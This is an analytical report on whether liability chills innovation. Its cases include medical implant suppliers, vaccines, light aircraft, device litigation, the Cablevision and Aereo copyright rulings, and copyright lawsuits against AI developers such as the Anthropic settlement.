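| Forecasters and business groups: Y2K failures would bring ruinous lawsuits | Legislative rescue, though few serious failures occurred |
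| Opponents of security liability: small firms and volunteers could not afford the risk | Untested: Congress has not passed such a law |
| Trade groups in 2022: strict liability would discourage European software developers | Untested: the rules apply from December 9, 2026 |
| DIHK and Freeman and colleagues: the directive will bring more claims | Untested: the rules apply from December 9, 2026 |
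| Kreps: the Los Angeles verdict would open the floodgates to more lawsuits | Untested: the verdict is recent, and both companies have appealed |
| Foundation for American Innovation: tort liability could halt software's dynamism | Untested: most American software makers still face little liability |

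## Which industries has liability really shrunk?

American makers of medical implants, childhood vaccines and light aircraft faced liability for defects, which software makers escaped. Each industry lost companies, suppliers or production during a wave of lawsuits, and Congress eventually changed the law for all three. The evidence that lawsuits caused these losses is strong for implants, fairly good for one vaccine and weaker for aircraft.

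### Medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration approved its product in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but several years later the implants began to break apart and damage the bone around them. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants and had plenty of money.

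DuPont had sold about five cents' worth of material for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), it won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million. A few thousand dollars at five cents each implies tens of thousands of implants, so DuPont spent hundreds of dollars on litigation for each one.

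Silicone suppliers had similar trouble. Many women with silicone breast implants sued, blaming leaks for their pain and sore joints. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Patients also sued its parent companies and other silicone suppliers, including General Electric.

Suppliers began to leave the implant business. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling material for permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would do the same within about a year, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs". In an industry survey from this period, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only to companies that agreed to cover the supplier's legal losses and could prove they had enough insurance to do so.

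#### Why a supplier leaves

Polymer suppliers earned only about 0.005 percent as much from implants as from their other markets, such as cars and textiles. But an implant can injure someone badly, and its maker is often a small company that goes bankrupt when claims arrive. Patients then sue the supplier because it can pay. The supplier doesn't design or test implants, so it can't easily tell careful makers from careless ones and charge them different prices. It can raise the price for everyone, but only up to what implant makers can afford.

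Galasso and Luo describe this choice with a simple model. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the most that each implant maker can pay for a unit is spread evenly between zero and $1. With no legal risk, the supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half the implant makers buy. If the supplier expects legal costs of 40 cents a unit, its best price is 70 cents, and only 30 percent buy. Once expected legal costs exceed $1 a unit, the supplier would lose money at any price an implant maker could pay, so it stops selling.

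The supplier loses almost nothing by leaving the implant market, and it still has good reason to invent new materials for its other customers. Implant makers, however, can't work without the supplier's materials. The model therefore predicts that innovation will fall among implant makers but not among suppliers, even though the suppliers face the lawsuits.

#### What happened to innovation

To test this, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 US medical device patents that inventors applied for between 1985 and 1995. They used difference-in-differences, comparing narrow patent categories made up mostly of implants with categories for other medical devices, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' failures could have discouraged inventors directly.

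Patenting of implants and other devices followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant patenting was about 36 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. That figure comes from the 2019 version of the study. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), also reports a large fall. Patenting of the polymers did not decline, even at DuPont.

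Implant makers seem to have invented less because of the shortage of materials, not because they feared being sued themselves or because patients no longer wanted implants. Foreign companies faced the same American liability law and the same patients when they sold implants in the United States, but they could buy materials from foreign suppliers more easily. American companies' implant patenting fell significantly relative to theirs. Hospital records also show no significant fall in implant operations compared with other procedures.

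Galasso and Luo estimate that at most 17 percent of the fall came from companies moving their research to other devices. In an appendix to the published version, they also report a larger decline for implants that relied on polymers than for other implants, although they warn that their method of sorting the two was imprecise. The shortage extended beyond polymers. In 1994 Paul Citron, a vice president of the device maker Medtronic, reported that some chip manufacturers were refusing to supply parts for implants.

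Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year. They estimated how many new hip and knee implants, pacemakers and heart catheters never reached the market, then multiplied by what an additional device is worth to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. Their main assumptions give $11.9 billion a year. The lower figure assumes that only 20 percent of hospitals would have considered using each new device. Both estimates use values from 2009 to 2015, well after the events. They also don't fully count the benefit of avoiding devices that might have failed as Vitek's did, so the net loss to society could be less than $4.1 billion a year.

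The study is still the best evidence that fear of liability can reduce innovation across a whole category of product, but it does not show that liability usually does so. *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (2023), by the same economists, calls the link between liability and innovation "complex and nuanced". *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found only a temporary fall in new products when patients sued device makers directly.

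#### The 1998 law

Congress responded in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. A supplier of parts or raw materials is no longer liable for harm from an implant unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet the agreed specifications. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss a case early, before their legal bills grow. The law does not cover claims over silicone breast implants. It also lets a court hold a supplier liable as a manufacturer if the two companies have common owners and the manufacturer can't pay, which stops a company from avoiding liability through a poorly funded subsidiary.

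A year after the law, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply. The gap in patenting began to shrink in 2000 and had closed by 2002, about four years after the law. Implant patenting did not then rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests that companies had lost several years of inventions rather than postponed them.

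Galasso and Luo do not claim that the law caused the recovery. Implant makers had also been looking for substitute materials and offering suppliers better insurance and stronger promises to cover their losses. But the gap stayed about the same from 1995 to the end of the decade, so these efforts alone do not seem to have been enough.

This damage could occur without any supplier losing in court. Congress found that courts had "very rarely" held suppliers liable, and President Clinton (1998), in his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, said courts had never done so. Courts already tended to protect suppliers of raw materials, but DuPont needed ten years to prove that the protection applied to it. Correctly predicting in 1990 that DuPont would win its cases would not have helped anyone foresee what happened to the implant industry.

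### Childhood vaccines and the insurance crisis

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In the early 1980s many parents came to believe that the whooping cough component had caused brain damage in their children. Later research did not support this, but families had begun suing well before then. The Supreme Court recounted the episode in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

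Lederle raised its price from less than a dollar a dose early in the decade to $11.40 in 1986, and it attributed $8 of the new price to liability. Parents couldn't easily refuse to pay, because states required the vaccine for school. The companies left a market where demand was fairly secure, which helps separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effect of the scare.

The manufacturers were also buying insurance during the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. American businesses' premiums for general liability cover roughly tripled in two years, and some towns, day-care centers and midwives couldn't find an insurer at any price. Some scholars blamed courts for expanding liability in ways that insurers couldn't predict. Others pointed to falling interest rates, which reduced what insurers earned by investing premiums, and to an earlier price war that had left them short of capital.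 Both probably mattered. To the extent that the second explanation is right, some of what looked like the cost of lawsuits came from a temporary problem in the insurance business.

Vaccine makers had reasons besides liability to leave the market. Companies had been abandoning vaccines for years before the DTP suits, because public agencies bought in bulk at low prices, regulation was expensive and other drugs earned more. These problems continued long after Congress limited liability for routine childhood vaccines, and the United States ran short of most of those vaccines in 2001 and 2002.

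That limit came in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must first bring their claims to a federal program, which pays for recognized injuries without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose funds the payments. Families who reject the result can still sue, but not over unavoidable side effects of a vaccine that was properly made and carried proper warnings. Unlike the implant law, the act gave injured people a new source of compensation in return for limiting their right to sue.

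Research suggests that the vaccine law may have increased innovation, but it doesn't separate the effect of reduced liability from the effects of other policies. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three federal policies that encouraged vaccination were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the 1986 law. The other two, a recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu shots, increased demand for vaccines without changing anyone's liability.

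### Light aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency. By the end of 1986, Cessna and Beech had shut down most production of single-engine piston planes, the kind amateur pilots usually fly. Piper, their main rival, had entered bankruptcy by 1991, according to the trade publication AIN (2024).

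Liability costs rose steeply over the same period. In 1963 the California Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products, and courts in other states followed. Crash survivors and victims' families began suing aircraft makers more often, and no law barred a suit because of the aircraft's age. A study for the manufacturers' trade association put the industry's spending on claims and legal defense at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper said liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built.

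This last figure overstates how much liability did to start the decline. Most claims concerned planes the companies had already sold, so the cost per new plane rose when production fell. The $210 million came to $84,000 for each of the roughly 2,500 aircraft the industry shipped in the mid-1980s, but it would have come to less than $12,000 each if the industry had still been shipping 18,000 a year. A recession could therefore cut sales first and make liability look like the cause, although the higher cost per plane would then push up prices and reduce sales further.

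There were many other reasons for sales to fall. The economy went into recession in 1980 and again in 1981, fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft. Manufacturers were also competing with their own used planes. A plane can fly for 30 years or more, so the thousands they sold each year in the 1970s were still available secondhand, and the new ones offered few improvements. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes built from kits than built by the traditional manufacturers.

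Interest in flying was also declining. The number of student pilots fell by more than a third between 1980 and 1994, even though students can learn in old planes. But shipments of new planes fell by about 95 percent from their peak, so declining interest explains only part of the drop.

#### The 1994 law and the recovery

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft or parts more than 18 years old. Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, had said the company would build piston planes again if Congress limited its liability, and Cessna resumed production in 1996. Shipments across the industry tripled to 2,816 by 2000. One large manufacturer told GAO it had about 80 open lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s.

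Shipments did recover, but only to 16 percent of their 1978 level by 2000. After inflation, the average new piston plane cost 25 percent more in 1999 than in 1994, which the industry attributed partly to better technology. The economy was also booming, and companies could now buy shares in a jet, which was bringing in customers who had never owned one.

GAO asked six experts to explain these trends, and they rated the law as the most important reason for the rise in manufacturing. Three of the six worked for aviation associations, and GAO did not compare aircraft with a similar industry that the law didn't cover. Their judgment is informed, but it is much weaker evidence than the implant study.

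It is also unclear how the law could have revived production. DuPont could avoid future lawsuits by refusing to sell to implant makers, but Cessna was liable for its old planes whether or not it built new ones. Its decision to build another plane should have depended only on the claims that plane might bring, which the law reduced only after 18 years. Old claims could still have stopped production if they used up the cash a company needed to operate, or if insurers based premiums on current sales. Both are plausible, but the law may have done more to repair the manufacturers' finances than to make new planes cheaper to produce.

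### What would have happened without Congress?

In all three industries, lawsuits threatened companies with costs far out of proportion to what they earned from the product. These costs were also hard to insure because nobody could predict how many people would sue or what juries would award. A company can raise its price to cover a large but predictable cost, but it has much more trouble pricing a risk that might come to nothing or to 200 times annual sales. Leaving the market may then be sensible even if the company expects to win.

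The implant industry would probably have survived without the 1998 law, but with fewer inventions. Its patenting showed no sign of catching up before then, and the largest firms, which could offer suppliers better insurance, suffered less than the rest. More of the work might have moved to foreign companies. DuPont's victories might eventually have reassured suppliers, but they had little reason to take even a small risk for such tiny sales.

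The outcome without a rescue is hardest to imagine for vaccines, because the government could not let them disappear. The government had already taken on liability for the swine flu vaccine in 1976, when insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. If Congress had done nothing in 1986, Lederle might have kept selling the DTP vaccine as a monopoly at a high price, since its price increase showed that customers would pay much of the cost of liability. A factory fire or a large verdict could then have left the country without the vaccine.

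Light aircraft come closest to showing what happens to an industry when Congress does not intervene, because Congress waited until production had almost stopped. The remaining companies still built business aircraft and a few piston planes. Even without the intervention, the economy would probably have raised production somewhat in the late 1990s, but perhaps Cessna would not have built piston planes.

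These cases also show the limits of the "legislative rescue" score. Congress acted on implants and aircraft only after years of damage, so the warnings about them were partly tested before the law changed. It is also no coincidence that all three industries got help, since Congress is more likely to step in when an industry is useful, well organized and visibly in trouble. A list of rescued industries will therefore overstate how often liability causes this kind of harm.

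| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Citron, of Medtronic, in 1994: device innovation would decline without protection for suppliers | Tested and borne out for implants as a product category |
| Congress in 1998: shortages of materials would make lifesaving devices unavailable | Legislative rescue, though implant operations had shown no significant fall by 1995 |
| A House committee in 1986: losing another vaccine maker could cause shortages and bring back preventable diseases | Legislative rescue |
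| Meyer, of Cessna: the company would build piston planes again if Congress limited its liability | Legislative rescue: Cessna resumed production two years after the law |

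## What do comparisons across many firms show?

Economists have compared many firms, states and product categories that faced different amounts of liability to find out what it does outside the worst-hit industries. Most of this work concerns American manufacturers, especially makers of medical devices, and it gives little support to the idea that liability generally discourages innovation. There is less research on copyright, and technology companies or their trade groups paid for much of it.

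### Why liability can push innovation either way

Galasso and Luo use a short model to show why liability discourages riskier products but encourages safer ones. In the model, a company sells an old product and can pay for research on a new one. Each product earns b before legal costs and has a probability r of injuring someone. An injury costs the company H, so its profit after liability is b − rH. The company chooses x, the probability that its research will succeed, and pays x²/2 for it. Its best choice equals the difference in profit between the two products:

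x = (b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new) × H

Suppose we measure money in millions of dollars, and the new product would earn $200,000 more than the old one before legal costs. Without liability, the company chooses a 20 percent chance of success. With liability, each injury costs it $500,000. If the new product is 20 percentage points more likely than the old one to injure someone, the company cuts its research until the chance of success is 10 percent. If the new product is 10 points less likely to injure someone, the company raises the chance of success to 25 percent. The effect on a whole industry therefore depends on whether the products it could invent are more or less dangerous than the ones they would replace.

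Being sued can delay new products even if the fear of being sued encourages research, because an actual lawsuit adds pressures that this model leaves out. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a suit, since the injured person may present the change as evidence that the original was defective. A company may also wait to learn what level of safety courts and regulators will demand.

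### Insurance costs and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs and research spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using insurance costs to measure liability. Companies with higher liability costs generally did more research. At the average liability cost, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15 percent. The relationship turned negative only at very high liability costs. Liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning products to avoid claims.

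The direction of causation is uncertain. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had high liability costs relative to sales. Companies that do a lot of research may simply attract more claims. Insurance costs were also an imperfect measure of legal risk in the 1980s, when premiums rose partly because of problems within the insurance business.

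Viscusi interprets the results more pessimistically than the 15 percent figure suggests. He thinks courts are biased against unfamiliar risks and that substantial liability costs discourage companies from introducing new products. He argues that even the additional research at moderate liability costs may not have been worthwhile, because customers might not have wanted to pay for the extra safety. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that state laws limiting liability led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. But a state's death rate depends on much besides product design, and Viscusi and Moore's data show harm to research only at the highest liability costs. The vaccine maker Lederle was presumably near that level, but most manufacturers were far below it.

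### Doctors' liability and device patents

*Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that the medical device industry has said for decades that high litigation costs dampen innovation and caps on damages encourage it. Many states passed such caps, so researchers can test the claim.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) examines caps on damages for pain, suffering and other harm that has no market price. Twenty-five states introduced or removed these caps between 1985 and 2005, and some did both. Using difference-in-differences, Galasso and Luo found that inventors in a state obtained about 14 percent fewer medical device patents while a cap was in force. The median state without a cap had 28 such patents a year, so 14 percent fewer would be a difference of about four.

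They explain the result through the doctors who use the devices. The average American doctor spends more than four years of a forty-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim. Doctors who fear lawsuits have a reason to use monitors, diagnostic tools and other equipment that makes mistakes less likely. A cap weakens that reason, so inventors have a smaller market. Consistent with this, patents fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics. Patents on nonmedical measuring instruments did not change significantly.

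The lost patents were mostly of middling quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. Caps had no significant effect on the most-cited or least-cited fifth of patents. Some of the missing devices might have protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients much, so the fall in patenting may not have made medicine worse.

Doctors' demand may not explain the whole effect. Most of the caps applied to injury suits in general, so they may also have reduced what manufacturers owed. Galasso and Luo assumed that federal law already blocked such suits against makers of devices that regulators had reviewed, but in their 2024 study they say it was unclear until 2008 how far this protection extended. A state's cap also mainly affected inventors in that state, which is odd because a device can sell nationwide. Galasso and Luo attribute much of this to practicing doctors who invent devices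 themselves. Whatever the reason, patenting fell when liability fell, which is the opposite of what the industry had predicted.

### Device makers during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They counted applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new products in narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves, and matched these to large federal proceedings in which one judge handles many similar claims. Sixteen of the companies faced such proceedings, over devices in 28 of the 2,089 categories. The proceedings included more than 215,000 individual cases.

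In the categories where a company was sued at some point, it had a 37 percent chance of applying for at least one new product in a year without active litigation. During litigation the chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. The proceedings lasted about seven years on average, so a company would apply in one or two of those years instead of two or three.

Sued companies applied less often only for the kind of device at issue. A suit over one type of hip implant, for example, did not reduce their applications for other types. Other companies selling the device at issue also applied less often, but their decline was about half as large. Applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after a suit ended, and the companies did not slow their patenting even during the suit.

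The companies seem to have been waiting for the litigation to finish. Applications dropped quickly and stayed low until the suit ended, however long it took. If companies had only needed time to develop safer designs, applications should have started to recover during the longest suits.

Losing in court does not explain the decline either. Defendants clearly lost only about 8 percent of the proceedings and won about 21 percent, and nearly all ended in some kind of settlement. The decline was slightly larger after losses and slightly smaller after wins, but the differences were not statistically significant. Predictions about the effect of a ruling may therefore leave out most of the harm, which begins when the suit is filed.

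#### How strong is the evidence?

A badly designed device could cause both lawsuits and a fall in new products, so Galasso and Luo looked for differences in litigation that had other causes. Lawyers search the FDA's public database of injuries and malfunctions for possible cases. But from 1999 to 2019 the agency let manufacturers file 5.8 million reports in a separate database that the public could not see. These hidden reports did not make lawsuits more likely, so devices with similar safety records could face different legal risks. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were exempt from many state liability claims, and lawsuits over those devices then became less common.

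When Galasso and Luo used either of these differences to isolate the effect of litigation, they found an even larger fall in applications. But when they compared only a company's most similar devices, the estimated fall was half their basic estimate and less certain. The evidence that litigation reduced applications is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 40 percent figure.

Devices that companies introduced during or after a suit had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so some of the difference might reflect lower use. Companies also filed more patents related to safety while a suit was in progress.

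Publicity may account for part of this improvement. Galasso and Luo, in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, describe a Los Angeles hospital that gave more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans. Courts cleared the scanner makers because the hospital had set up its machine wrongly. Even so, patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other features of such equipment. Worried customers can evidently push manufacturers toward safety even when courts don't hold them liable.

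The sample may also overstate the recovery after lawsuits, because it consisted of large companies and excluded those active for fewer than five years in the 2000s. Vitek, the jaw implant maker that went bankrupt in 1990, could not have been included. A large company can move staff to another product during a seven-year suit, but a company with one product may fail before the suit ends.

### The Cablevision ruling and investment in cloud computing

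In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recording service that stored programs on its own servers when customers pressed "record", so they needed no recording machine at home. Television and film companies sued, and a trial judge ruled against Cablevision in March 2007. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in August 2008, holding that the customer, not Cablevision, made the recording, and that sending customers their own copies was not a public performance.

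The case mattered to cloud computing companies, which store files and run software for customers over the internet. Michael Kwun of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that holding Cablevision liable merely for housing the servers could "imperil" many other services, including ones from Amazon, Apple and Google.

In a 2011 paper, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment*, the Harvard Business School economist Josh Lerner concluded that the victory had added between $728 million and $1.3 billion to US venture investment in cloud computing over two and a half years. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, funded the research. Lerner suggested that the added investment might be equivalent to $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary corporate research, because he had earlier found that venture capital produced three to four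 times as many patents per dollar. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) kept the range for venture investment but dropped this conversion. The trade group helped to fund this later version too, as did Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse.

Lerner and Rafert compared the United States with the European Union, where the ruling had no force. They measured cloud companies' share of venture investment in information technology from 2006 to 2010. After the ruling, the share rose about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe.

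Several findings suggest the ruling had some effect. Investment rose significantly for companies that store customers' files, but not for companies that mainly sell online software and were less exposed to copyright suits. It also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the Second Circuit's decisions are binding. Internet companies in general saw no such rise. Shares in 25 companies with cloud businesses rose 1.2 to 1.4 percent more than expected in the two days around the decision.

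#### Why the dollar figure is doubtful

The main comparison has only 40 observations, one for each region in each quarter. Before the ruling, European cloud companies received about $7 million in investment a quarter, compared with $131 million for those in the United States. A typical first investment in a startup was $6 million to $13 million, so one deal could double Europe's total for a quarter.

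US cloud investment rose to an average of about $185 million a quarter after the ruling. Over ten quarters, that is about $537 million more than at the old rate. Even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect, $728 million, is larger than this increase. Both figures can be right only if investment would have fallen without the ruling, which is possible because the financial crisis worsened sharply a month later. But if US cloud investment would have grown by 27 percent without the ruling, as Europe's did, the ruling would account for only about $180 million.

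Lerner and Rafert also studied rulings against online recorders in France and Germany. In November 2008 a Paris court ordered a French service called Wizzgo to pay more than €440,000, and Wizzgo and similar French companies stopped operating. Lerner and Rafert estimate that the ruling cost France about $16 million in cloud investment over two years. But French cloud companies had received no venture capital in the three years before the ruling, and they received about $450,000 a quarter afterward. The estimated loss reflects investment growing less in France than in the rest of the EU, which could have had many causes.

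Unlike Carrier's interviews about Napster, this research has a comparison group and measures money that investors spent. Based on its findings, it is reasonably likely that a copyright ruling can affect investment in the businesses it most directly concerns, but the research does not give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

### What investors said they would do

Le Merle, Sarma and colleagues at the consulting firm Booz & Company surveyed 189 angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, and interviewed 24 venture capitalists for *The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment*. Google paid for the study while defending YouTube against Viacom.

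At the time, 27 percent of the angel investors were interested in investing in a company that hosts, distributes or finds digital content. Only 5 percent said they would be if websites were liable for what their users uploaded. The report describes this as an 81 percent fall in the pool of interested investors. Limiting the penalties for websites that acted in good faith would have raised the share to 58 percent. These answers suggest that investors worry about the size of the penalties as well as liability itself.

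The answers probably exaggerate how much liability would deter investors. The respondents lost nothing by turning down an imaginary company, and investors benefit if lawmakers believe that liability will drive investment away. Some of the answers are also hard to take literally. The respondents wanted an additional return of 20 times their investment to accept liability for websites, although angel investors typically get back about three times what they put in. They seem to have been expressing strong dislike of liability rather than calculating the return they would need.

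The survey also counted investors rather than the money they would invest. A startup needs only a few backers, so a smaller pool might still finance the best companies. Nearly all the venture capitalists agreed that removing the safe harbor would reduce investment, and they are probably right about the direction of the effect. But 89 percent of the angel investors also said that large, uncertain damages made them uncomfortable, yet YouTube and many similar companies found investors when US copyright law already allowed such damages.

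### Aereo's defeat

Aereo, a New York startup, built its business around the Cablevision decision. It assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna, used it to receive broadcast television and sent the programs over the internet. Aereo argued that, because each subscriber had a separate antenna and copy, it was not performing the programs in public.

Aereo's lawyer, David Frederick, told the Supreme Court in April 2014 that the cloud computing industry was "freaked out" about the case. Barry Diller, the media executive who had backed Aereo, said the company would be finished if it lost. In June the Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo, mainly because its service closely resembled cable television. The majority said it was not deciding how the law applied to cloud computing. Even so, Lerner and Rafert report that observers thought the ruling had brought back substantial uncertainty.

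Aereo suspended its service within days of the ruling and filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Cloud computing kept growing. Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose by about 49 percent in 2014, 70 percent in 2015 and 55 percent in 2016, when they reached $12.2 billion. Amazon mainly served businesses, so it had less to fear than a company that stored people's films and music. But revenue also grew at Dropbox, which stores customers' own files, from about $600 million in 2015 to $1.1 billion in 2017.

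These sales figures cover established companies, so they don't show whether investors avoided startups that resembled Aereo. Online video recorders survived, often as part of services licensed by broadcasters. YouTube TV, for instance, included a recorder when it launched in 2017. As in Grokster, the Court ruled on a narrow ground, so we don't know what a ruling against remote storage in general would have done.

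### How large, how long and how widespread?

For most manufacturers, the ordinary risk of liability seems to have encouraged research slightly or had little effect. The two best-known estimates, of 14 and 15 percent, both link more liability with more innovation. Neither shows that more liability would always increase innovation, and Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that high enough liability reduces it.

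Actual lawsuits can do serious damage within a product category, but their effect across the 45 device companies was small. Active suits affected only 0.4 percent of the combinations of company, category and year. Even after allowing for companies usually introducing more products in those categories, a 40 percent fall there implies a loss of only about half a percent of all the years in which a company applied for a new product. Rivals' smaller declines would add to this loss.

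The damage spread further in the implant industry because suppliers could stop selling to it at almost no cost, whereas a device maker can't so easily leave its own business. How far the damage from a lawsuit spreads may therefore depend less on the size of the claim than on whether the defendant supplies other companies and can stop supplying them at little cost.

New device applications stayed low while the suits lasted and for about a year afterward, so faster proceedings might protect innovation better than lower damages would. Galasso and Luo suggest reforms such as a fixed timetable. But a timetable would not help a company that a single award could ruin, and these studies provide little evidence about small companies.

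The product liability findings also depend heavily on one industry, medical devices, and on two economists, Galasso and Luo. The FDA reviews many medical devices before sale, which probably keeps some of the most dangerous off the market. Companies in an industry without such reviews might face more claims or less predictable ones. In the Brookings article, Galasso and Luo expect liability to reduce innovation when damages are exceptionally high, when safer designs are unavailable or too expensive, or when the outcome of litigation is very uncertain.

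| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical device industry: caps on damages would encourage innovation | Tested and wrong for device patents on average |
| Kwun, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation: holding Cablevision liable could imperil other online services | Untested: Cablevision won on appeal |
| Angel investors in the Booz survey: most of those interested would withdraw if websites were liable for users' uploads | Untested: Congress kept the safe harbor |
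| Diller: Aereo would be finished if it lost | Tested and borne out for the firm |
| Frederick, for Aereo: the case threatened cloud computing | Tested and wrong for the industry under the narrow ruling; untested under a broader one |

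## Has copyright liability crippled AI development?

Companies build generative AI models, which produce new text, images or music, by copying enormous numbers of existing works and training software to find patterns in them. They often do this without asking the copyright owners. By June 2026 plaintiffs had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, and most of the notable ones concerned copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed eight more that month. One developer has agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but US courts have not settled whether training a generative model on copyrighted works is legal.

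### What investors and trade groups predicted

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, told the US Copyright Office in October 2023 that imposing "actual or potential copyright liability" on developers of AI models "will either kill or significantly hamper their development" (a16z 2023). It argued that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that the law allowed copying works to train models. If developers had to license everything they copied, a16z said, they would owe tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year in royalties. It argued that the largest companies might be able to pay, but startups would be "shut out of the development race entirely".

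The second prediction came in August 2025, after a judge let authors bring a class action against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Heise's *AI industry fears largest ever class action copyright lawsuit in the US* reported trade groups' fear that the case could "financially ruin" the whole American AI industry. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, told the Ninth Circuit in a joint brief with four other groups that the case "threatens an entire industry with ruinous financial liability". The groups predicted that investors would avoid AI companies, and that Anthropic would probably have to settle before any appeals court could review the legal questions.

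NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, warned in a separate brief that a class action could freeze innovation while those questions remained open, according to MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*.

All of these groups had an interest in the outcome. The Consumer Technology Association, which Gary Shapiro heads, joined the TechNet brief, as did the association that helped pay for Lerner's research on the Cablevision ruling.

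### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025, and he treated the company's various copies separately:

- Training Claude on the books was fair use, because the model learned from them in order to write something different.
- Anthropic had also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. This was fair use too, since each scan replaced a paper copy that the company had paid for.
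- Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library. This was not fair use, even though the company might later train a model on some of them.

In July Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirated collections and set a trial for December. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal. On August 26, less than three weeks after the trade groups filed their brief, Anthropic and the authors announced a settlement.

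In July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit by authors. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case and says she rejected arguments that it was too small. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to AP (2026). The authors' lawyers will receive about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

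#### Seven million works or 482,000?

The trade groups warned that damages could exceed the annual output of Switzerland. They reached that total by multiplying seven million possible claims by $150,000, the maximum statutory damages per work for willful infringement. But many of the files were duplicates, and the class included only books registered with the Copyright Office by certain deadlines, which left about 7 percent of the original number.

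| Amount per work | 7 million works | 482,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $5.25 billion | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $21.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $210 billion | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $1.05 trillion | $72.3 billion |

Per work, the settlement was about four times the ordinary minimum damages and 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement. In all, it was about one seven-hundredth of the largest total the trade groups had in mind.

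Their fear for Anthropic was still reasonable. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, less than the maximum award even for the shorter list of books. A jury might well have found the infringement willful, since Anthropic knew it was using pirate sites. A company in that position has good reason to settle even if it expects a much smaller award. Anthropic settled before the Ninth Circuit decided whether to hear its appeal, as the trade groups had predicted.

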